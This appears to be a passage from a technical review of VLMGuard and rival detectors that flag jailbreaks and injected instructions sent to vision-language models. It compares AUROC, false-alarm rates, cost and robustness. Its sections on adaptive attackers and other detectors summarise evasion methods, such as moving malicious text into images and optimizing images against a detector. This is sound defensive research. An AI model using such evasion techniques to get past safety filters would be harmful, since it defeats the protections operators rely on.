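Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the older benchmarks were too easy. They confirmed that fewer than 200 correct labels were enough to match training on noisy labels on four of six older datasets. Two harder tasks, with 31 and 77 categories, required more than 1,000. On a third, where over 90% of examples belonged to one category, even all the available correct labels were not enough. Detecting malicious prompts involves only two categories, like some of the easy tasks, but malicious prompts are rare, which makes the data imbalanced like that of the third hard task. The text results therefore don't settle which approach would work better here.

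The paper does not report results for a classifier trained on the 100 correct labels alone. This is the most important missing comparison for its central claim, and it would take almost no effort to run. The paper also does not try training on the provisional labels first and then on the 100 correct ones, a simple combination that Zhu and colleagues found hard to beat.

What the paper does offer is a comparison with GuardRank, a detector trained on the fully labeled training sets. Both used LLaVA-1.6-7B:

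| AUROC (%) | JailBreakV and GPT4V | VLGuard and MLLMGuard | VLGuard and MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRank, full labels | 98.03 | 92.17 | 88.14 |
| VLMGuard | 96.58 | 91.94 | 90.47 |

On the first pairing, GuardRank had 38,400 labeled prompts, 22,377 of them malicious, while VLMGuard had 100 labels and 80 malicious prompts that were not marked as malicious. VLMGuard still came within 1.5 points of GuardRank, which is impressive. But GuardRank is a different detector, so the comparison does not isolate the value of labels. VLMGuard's lead on the last pairing suggests that a detector trained with full labels could do better there than GuardRank did. Training VLMGuard's own network on the true labels would give a better estimate of what is achievable with full labels.

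### Cost and deployment

Running the classifier takes little time or memory. Fang and colleagues measured 0.25 milliseconds per prompt on one A100 graphics processor and 2.52 MB of additional memory. The memory figure looks too low, because representations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B have 3,584 numbers, so the first layer alone would need about 3.7 million weights, or 7 MB at two bytes each. Either amount is negligible compared with the memory the VLM uses.

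These figures are complete only when the operator serves an open VLM and attaches the classifier to it. The model has to process the prompt anyway, and the classifier's input is a representation the model computes in doing so, so the operator can stop a flagged prompt before the model generates an answer.

If the assistant is a closed model such as GPT-5.4, the operator has no access to its representations. VLMGuard proposes running a small open VLM in front of it and forwarding only the prompts that the classifier passes. The operator must run an additional VLM pass on every prompt and keep that model in memory, which takes about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. The pass can stop at the layer that the classifier uses, which saves some time. The classifier also uses the open model's representation of the prompt, where noise that an attacker has tuned to the closed model may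 leave little trace. The paper does not test that case.

In either arrangement, changing the VLM that supplies the representations means recomputing them for the whole collection, choosing a new layer with labeled prompts, and retraining the classifier. Fang's team recommends using the score to flag prompts for human review rather than to block users silently.

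## Detection results and comparison with other detectors

### The 2024 tests

All the evidence on how VLMGuard handles injected instructions comes from its 2024 version. Du and colleagues used 25 photographs from the ImageNet collection and copies altered by noise. The noise steered the VLM toward answering in another language, with a political slant, with a different level of formality, with a different sentiment, or with added spam. The questions paired with the images were harmless. The unlabeled collection had 800 prompts built from 20 of the photographs, and 8 of the prompts were malicious (π = 0.01). The test used the other five photographs and 20 new questions.

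VLMGuard's AUROC averaged 92.87% on LLaVA and 92.11% on Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision. Perplexity came second on both, with 79.66% and 87.93%, and did better than VLMGuard at detecting one type of attack, those meant to change the sentiment of Phi-3's answers (88.08% against 81.28%). Perplexity is a score for text, but it can detect altered images even when clean and altered images come with the same questions. This is probably because the VLM computes the probability of each word after processing the image, so noise in the image changes how predictable the question is to the model.

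These results are fairly narrow evidence about prompt injection, because every malicious image carried optimized noise and every benign image was clean. The detector may have learned to recognize the noise rather than the instruction. An instruction written in plain letters, such as "Hire him" on a scanned résumé, would have no such noise.

For jailbreaks, Du and colleagues took questions from XSTest, which contains unsafe questions and safe ones that sound similar. They paired the safe questions with clean images and the unsafe ones with adversarial images. VLMGuard scored 94.27% on LLaVA and 95.74% on Phi-3. Its lead was much smaller here, as GradSafe reached 91.09% on LLaVA and perplexity reached 93.46% on Phi-3. With the larger LLaVA-1.6-13B, VLMGuard scored 96.01% on jailbreaks and 95.27% on injected instructions.

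A detector trained only on the language-switching images still scored 91.74% on the jailbreaks. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMGuard generalizes to new kinds of attack. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the detector is picking up image noise, because the malicious images are the noisy ones in both datasets.

### Results on the 2026 datasets

The 2026 version uses three pairs of datasets. In the first, malicious prompts come from JailBreakV, which has 20,000 text-based and 8,000 image-based jailbreaks, and benign prompts come from GPT4V-Caption, a set of image captions. The other two combine VLGuard with prompts from either MLLMGuard, a safety benchmark, or MSSBench. The table compares VLMGuard with GPT-5.4, the best of the models asked to judge the prompts directly, and with the two other detectors that use a VLM's representations. LLaVA is LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen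 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and π is 0.005.

| AUROC (%) | JailBreakV and GPT4V | VLGuard and MLLMGuard | VLGuard and MSSBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 94.18 | 86.41 | 87.62 | 89.40 |
| HiddenDetect on LLaVA | 90.27 | 88.87 | 86.46 | 88.53 |
| ASTRA on LLaVA | 90.13 | 82.11 | 79.34 | 83.86 |
| VLMGuard on LLaVA | 96.58 | 91.94 | 90.47 | 93.00 |
| HiddenDetect on Qwen | 83.32 | 70.34 | 76.04 | 76.57 |
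| ASTRA on Qwen | 94.03 | 80.52 | 73.54 | 82.70 |
| VLMGuard on Qwen | 98.06 | 94.37 | 91.95 | 94.79 |

VLMGuard scores highest on every pairing with both VLMs. Its improvement over GPT-5.4 is 5.39 points with Qwen, the figure Fang and colleagues report in their abstract, and 3.6 points with LLaVA. The smallest lead is 2.4 points, over GPT-5.4 on the JailBreakV pairing with LLaVA. On VLGuard and MLLMGuard with LLaVA, VLMGuard leads HiddenDetect by 3.1 points, but this lead is not very reliable because VLMGuard's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over five runs.

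The older detectors did much worse outside the first pairing. On Qwen, the perplexity detector's score fell from 84.84% on JailBreakV to between 52% and 54% on the other two, and Gradient Cuff's fell from 94.56% to about 74%. JailBreakV is probably the easiest test because many of its jailbreaks rely on unusual text.

VLMGuard also improved with a larger VLM. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it reached 99.05% on the JailBreakV pairing and 97.48% on VLGuard and MSSBench. When Fang and colleagues asked the same model to rate the prompts directly, it scored 91.76% and 82.95%. This is good evidence that a model's representations can separate the datasets' two classes better than its direct ratings do.

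High scores could also come from differences between datasets that are unrelated to malicious intent, such as the style of the questions. Fang and colleagues checked this by testing on VLGuard alone, where the benign and malicious prompts share a source. VLMGuard scored 91.06% on Qwen, compared with 84.05% for ASTRA and 68.76% for HiddenDetect, so source differences probably don't explain its results on the two VLGuard pairings.

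The JailBreakV pairing has no such control, since every malicious prompt comes from one dataset and every benign prompt from another. The transfer test is limited evidence that the detector does more than tell the two datasets apart. A detector trained on VLGuard and MLLMGuard scored 94.83% on the JailBreakV pairing without training on either of its sources, about three points below the detector trained on the pairing itself. Most of the performance on this pairing therefore does not require learning the quirks of its two datasets.

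To see how much the image contributes, Fang and colleagues ran VLMGuard on a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, using VLGuard and MSSBench. AUROC was 79.65%, down from 91.95% with the vision-language model. Other differences between the two models may explain some of the drop, but a large drop would be expected when the safety of a request depends on the image.

### What the labels count as malicious

Fang and colleagues' examples from VLGuard include requests for medical treatment advice and for financial advice based on an advertisement. VLMGuard scored these much higher than requests to describe the same images. This matches the dataset's labels, but many operators would want their assistant to answer such questions and would consider these detections false alarms.

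The labels may also explain some of VLMGuard's lead over GPT-5.4. Fang and colleagues used 100 prompts labeled under the datasets' rules to choose VLMGuard's settings, but they did not tell GPT-5.4 which kinds of advice the datasets prohibit. They asked it for the probability that a request would lead to "a harmful or unsafe answer". Giving GPT-5.4 the rules, or a few labeled examples, would make the comparison fairer. Models newer than GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, may also be better judges.

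Fang and colleagues checked whether the malicious prompts work by using Qwen2.5-VL-72B to judge Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. The judge rated the answers to between 94% and 98% of the prompts as unsafe. Fang and colleagues don't report the rate for benign prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the judge calling answers unsafe too readily.

### False alarms

A detector with an AUROC above 90% can still miss many malicious prompts or flag many benign ones. Fang and colleagues report that VLMGuard has an AUROC of 94.37% for VLGuard and MLLMGuard on Qwen. It catches 74.5% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate and 33.27% at a 0.1% rate. Catching 95% requires a false-positive rate of 10.84%.

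Suppose an operator receives 100,000 prompts, of which 0.5% are malicious. That makes 500 malicious prompts and 99,500 benign ones. If the detector performs as it did in the test, the results are roughly:

| Threshold | Malicious prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of malicious prompts | 475 | 10,786 |
| 1% false-positive rate | 372 | 995 |
| 0.1% false-positive rate | 166 | 100 |

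At the 1% threshold, about 27% of the flagged prompts are malicious. That could be precise enough for a team of reviewers, but an assistant that automatically refused every flagged prompt would reject nearly three legitimate prompts for each malicious one.

The last row is the least reliable. The test set has only 558 benign prompts, and 0.1% of 558 is about half a prompt, so the threshold has to allow no false alarms. The 33.27% is the share of malicious prompts that score above the highest-scoring benign prompt, and one more unusual benign prompt in the test could change it considerably. No false alarms among 558 prompts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, which would mean about 500 false alarms in the example instead of 100.

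Fang and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.62%. This measure depends on the share of malicious prompts, which is 51% in the test set, so it would be much lower for an operator if only 0.5% of the prompts were malicious.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the detector can change prompts to avoid it. Fang and colleagues tested such changes on VLGuard and MSSBench with Qwen, without retraining the detector. When they moved the malicious text into the image, VLMGuard's AUROC was 95.65%, compared with 61.36% for ASTRA and 59.90% for HiddenDetect.

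This is higher than VLMGuard's 91.95% on the original prompts, which is surprising because an attack is meant to make detection harder. The attack turned all the malicious prompts, but none of the benign ones, into pictures of text, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. A harder test would include benign pictures of text, such as screenshots and scanned letters.

Images optimized against the detector were more effective, reducing VLMGuard's AUROC to 82.36%. ASTRA scored 55.77% and HiddenDetect 48.85%, which is no better than guessing. These results come from a single attack, and a more persistent attacker might reduce performance further. Fang and colleagues don't report whether the altered prompts still produced harmful answers, or how many VLMGuard would catch at a low false-positive rate.

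A third test used the rewordings of the malicious prompts that the detector scored lowest. VLMGuard still gave these an average score of 0.89, against 0.64 for HiddenDetect and 0.63 for ASTRA. The three detectors' scores are not on a common scale, though, so the averages don't show how many prompts each would catch.

### An independent test

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, tested the 2024 version of VLMGuard as a competitor to their own detector, which is also called VLMShield. They fixed a threshold for each detector and measured the share of malicious prompts that got past it and the share of benign prompts that it correctly let through. These are the ranges across their datasets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

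| Detector | Malicious prompts missed | Benign prompts passed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard (2024) | 5.72–13.96% | 96.08–98.20% | 1.95 s |
| ASTRA | 1.72–7.83% | 94.64–98.46% | 1.62 s |
| VLMShield | 0–2.13% | 96.33–100% | 0.34 s |

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLMGuard missed 9.26% to 22.95% of malicious prompts, passed 95.00% to 96.92% of benign ones, and took 2.33 seconds per prompt. With both VLMs, it did worst on HADES, a set of image-based jailbreaks.

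These results reverse the ranking of VLMGuard and ASTRA. The conflict is clearest on JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption, which both papers used with the same Qwen model. Fang and colleagues reported 98.06% for VLMGuard and 94.03% for ASTRA. Qi and colleagues found that VLMGuard missed 11.82% of the image-based jailbreaks and 5.72% of the text-based ones, while ASTRA missed about 2% of each and passed slightly more of the benign captions.

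The two papers' results for VLMGuard are compatible, since a detector with an AUROC near 98% could easily miss this many attacks at a false-positive rate below 3%. The conflict is mostly in the results for ASTRA. Both detectors depend on setup choices, so the ranking will stay uncertain until someone tests the current VLMGuard and ASTRA under the same conditions.

The detection times are also far longer than the 0.25 milliseconds that Fang and colleagues measured for the prompt classifier alone. Qi and colleagues count detection as a separate step before the VLM answers, so their figure is more relevant to operators who use a separate VLM as a filter.

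VLMShield uses a small neural network to classify features from CLIP, a smaller model that represents images and text in a shared space. It does not use the protected VLM. Qi and colleagues trained the network on about 35,500 labeled prompts, some of them from JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption, which gives VLMShield an advantage on those two datasets. But it also missed at most 2.13% of the attacks from five datasets outside its training data. VLMShield is a strong alternative to VLMGuard when an operator has enough labeled data.

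### Other recent detectors

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced Learning to Detect (LoD) in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. It learns to separate safe requests from openly harmful ones at each layer of the VLM, then flags prompts whose pattern across the layers differs from that of safe requests. Its AUROC, averaged over six types of jailbreak it had not trained on, ranged from 97% to 98.4% across three VLMs.

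Liang and colleagues' tests also show that detectors with fixed rules can fail badly on particular attacks. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect scored 98.91% on HADES but 32.71% on MML, an attack that disguises the request as a puzzle spread across image and text. GradSafe scored 99.03% on MML but 3.49% on UMK, which optimizes both the image and the text. A score this far below 50% means the detector consistently rated the attacks as safer than the benign prompts. VLMGuard might avoid such failures because it learns its rule from data, but the tests did not include it.

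On LLaVA, LoD had an AUROC of 96.45% for MML attacks but caught none of them at a 1% false-positive rate. A few benign prompts scored higher than every MML prompt, which barely affects AUROC but causes LoD to miss all the MML attacks at that threshold.

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses no harmful training examples. It uses GPT-4o to turn written safety policies into a list of unsafe concepts, then trains a small network on how safe prompts relate to those concepts in CLIP's representations. It treats prompts that don't fit the learned pattern as suspicious, and it updates the list during use. This would suit an operator who has clear policies but no examples of attacks.

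SALLIE finds the labeled prompts whose representations are most similar to a new prompt's and checks how many of them are malicious. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) studied which of the detector's settings carry over from one VLM to another, using F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks. On image prompts with Phi-3.5, settings shared across models gave an F1 of 0.50, and resetting only the threshold raised it to 0.99. With Gemma-3, resetting the threshold made no difference, but choosing all the settings again raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.83. VLMGuard would probably also need its settings adjusted for each model, since its best layer varies between models.

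Azov and colleagues also tested instructions injected into images as visible text, which neither version of VLMGuard did. On Phi-3.5, with all settings chosen for that model, SALLIE missed none of them, but it flagged 11% of benign image prompts. On Gemma-3, it missed 1% of the injections from one benchmark and all 140 from another. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector based on representations will catch injected instructions on a new VLM just because it caught them on an old one.

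These methods differ considerably in what they require:

| Detector | Examples needed | Access to a VLM's internals | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard | 981–16,103 unlabeled prompts and 100 labeled ones | Yes | One VLM pass |
| VLMShield | About 35,500 labeled prompts | No | CLIP only |
| LoD | 200 pairs of safe and openly harmful prompts, plus about 500 safe prompts | Yes | One VLM pass |
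| JailDAM | Safe prompts and written policies | No | CLIP only |
| SALLIE | About 65,000 labeled prompts, plus over 20,000 for calibration | Yes | One VLM pass |

LoD most directly challenges VLMGuard's premise that a shortage of labeled data is the main obstacle to training a detector. It needs a few hundred labeled examples, and the harmful ones can be openly harmful requests, which are much easier to collect than working jailbreaks. VLMGuard still has the advantage that its training data can include whatever attacks users are currently sending.

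The published scores don't show which detector detects more. LoD's AUROC was measured on different attacks and benign prompts. SALLIE's F1 isn't comparable either, because it depends on the threshold and on a test set in which about 60% of the prompts are malicious. Even the same detector can get very different scores on the same type of attack. For example, HiddenDetect's AUROC against MML on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 33.69% in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the LoD paper, and 56.97% in the revised version.
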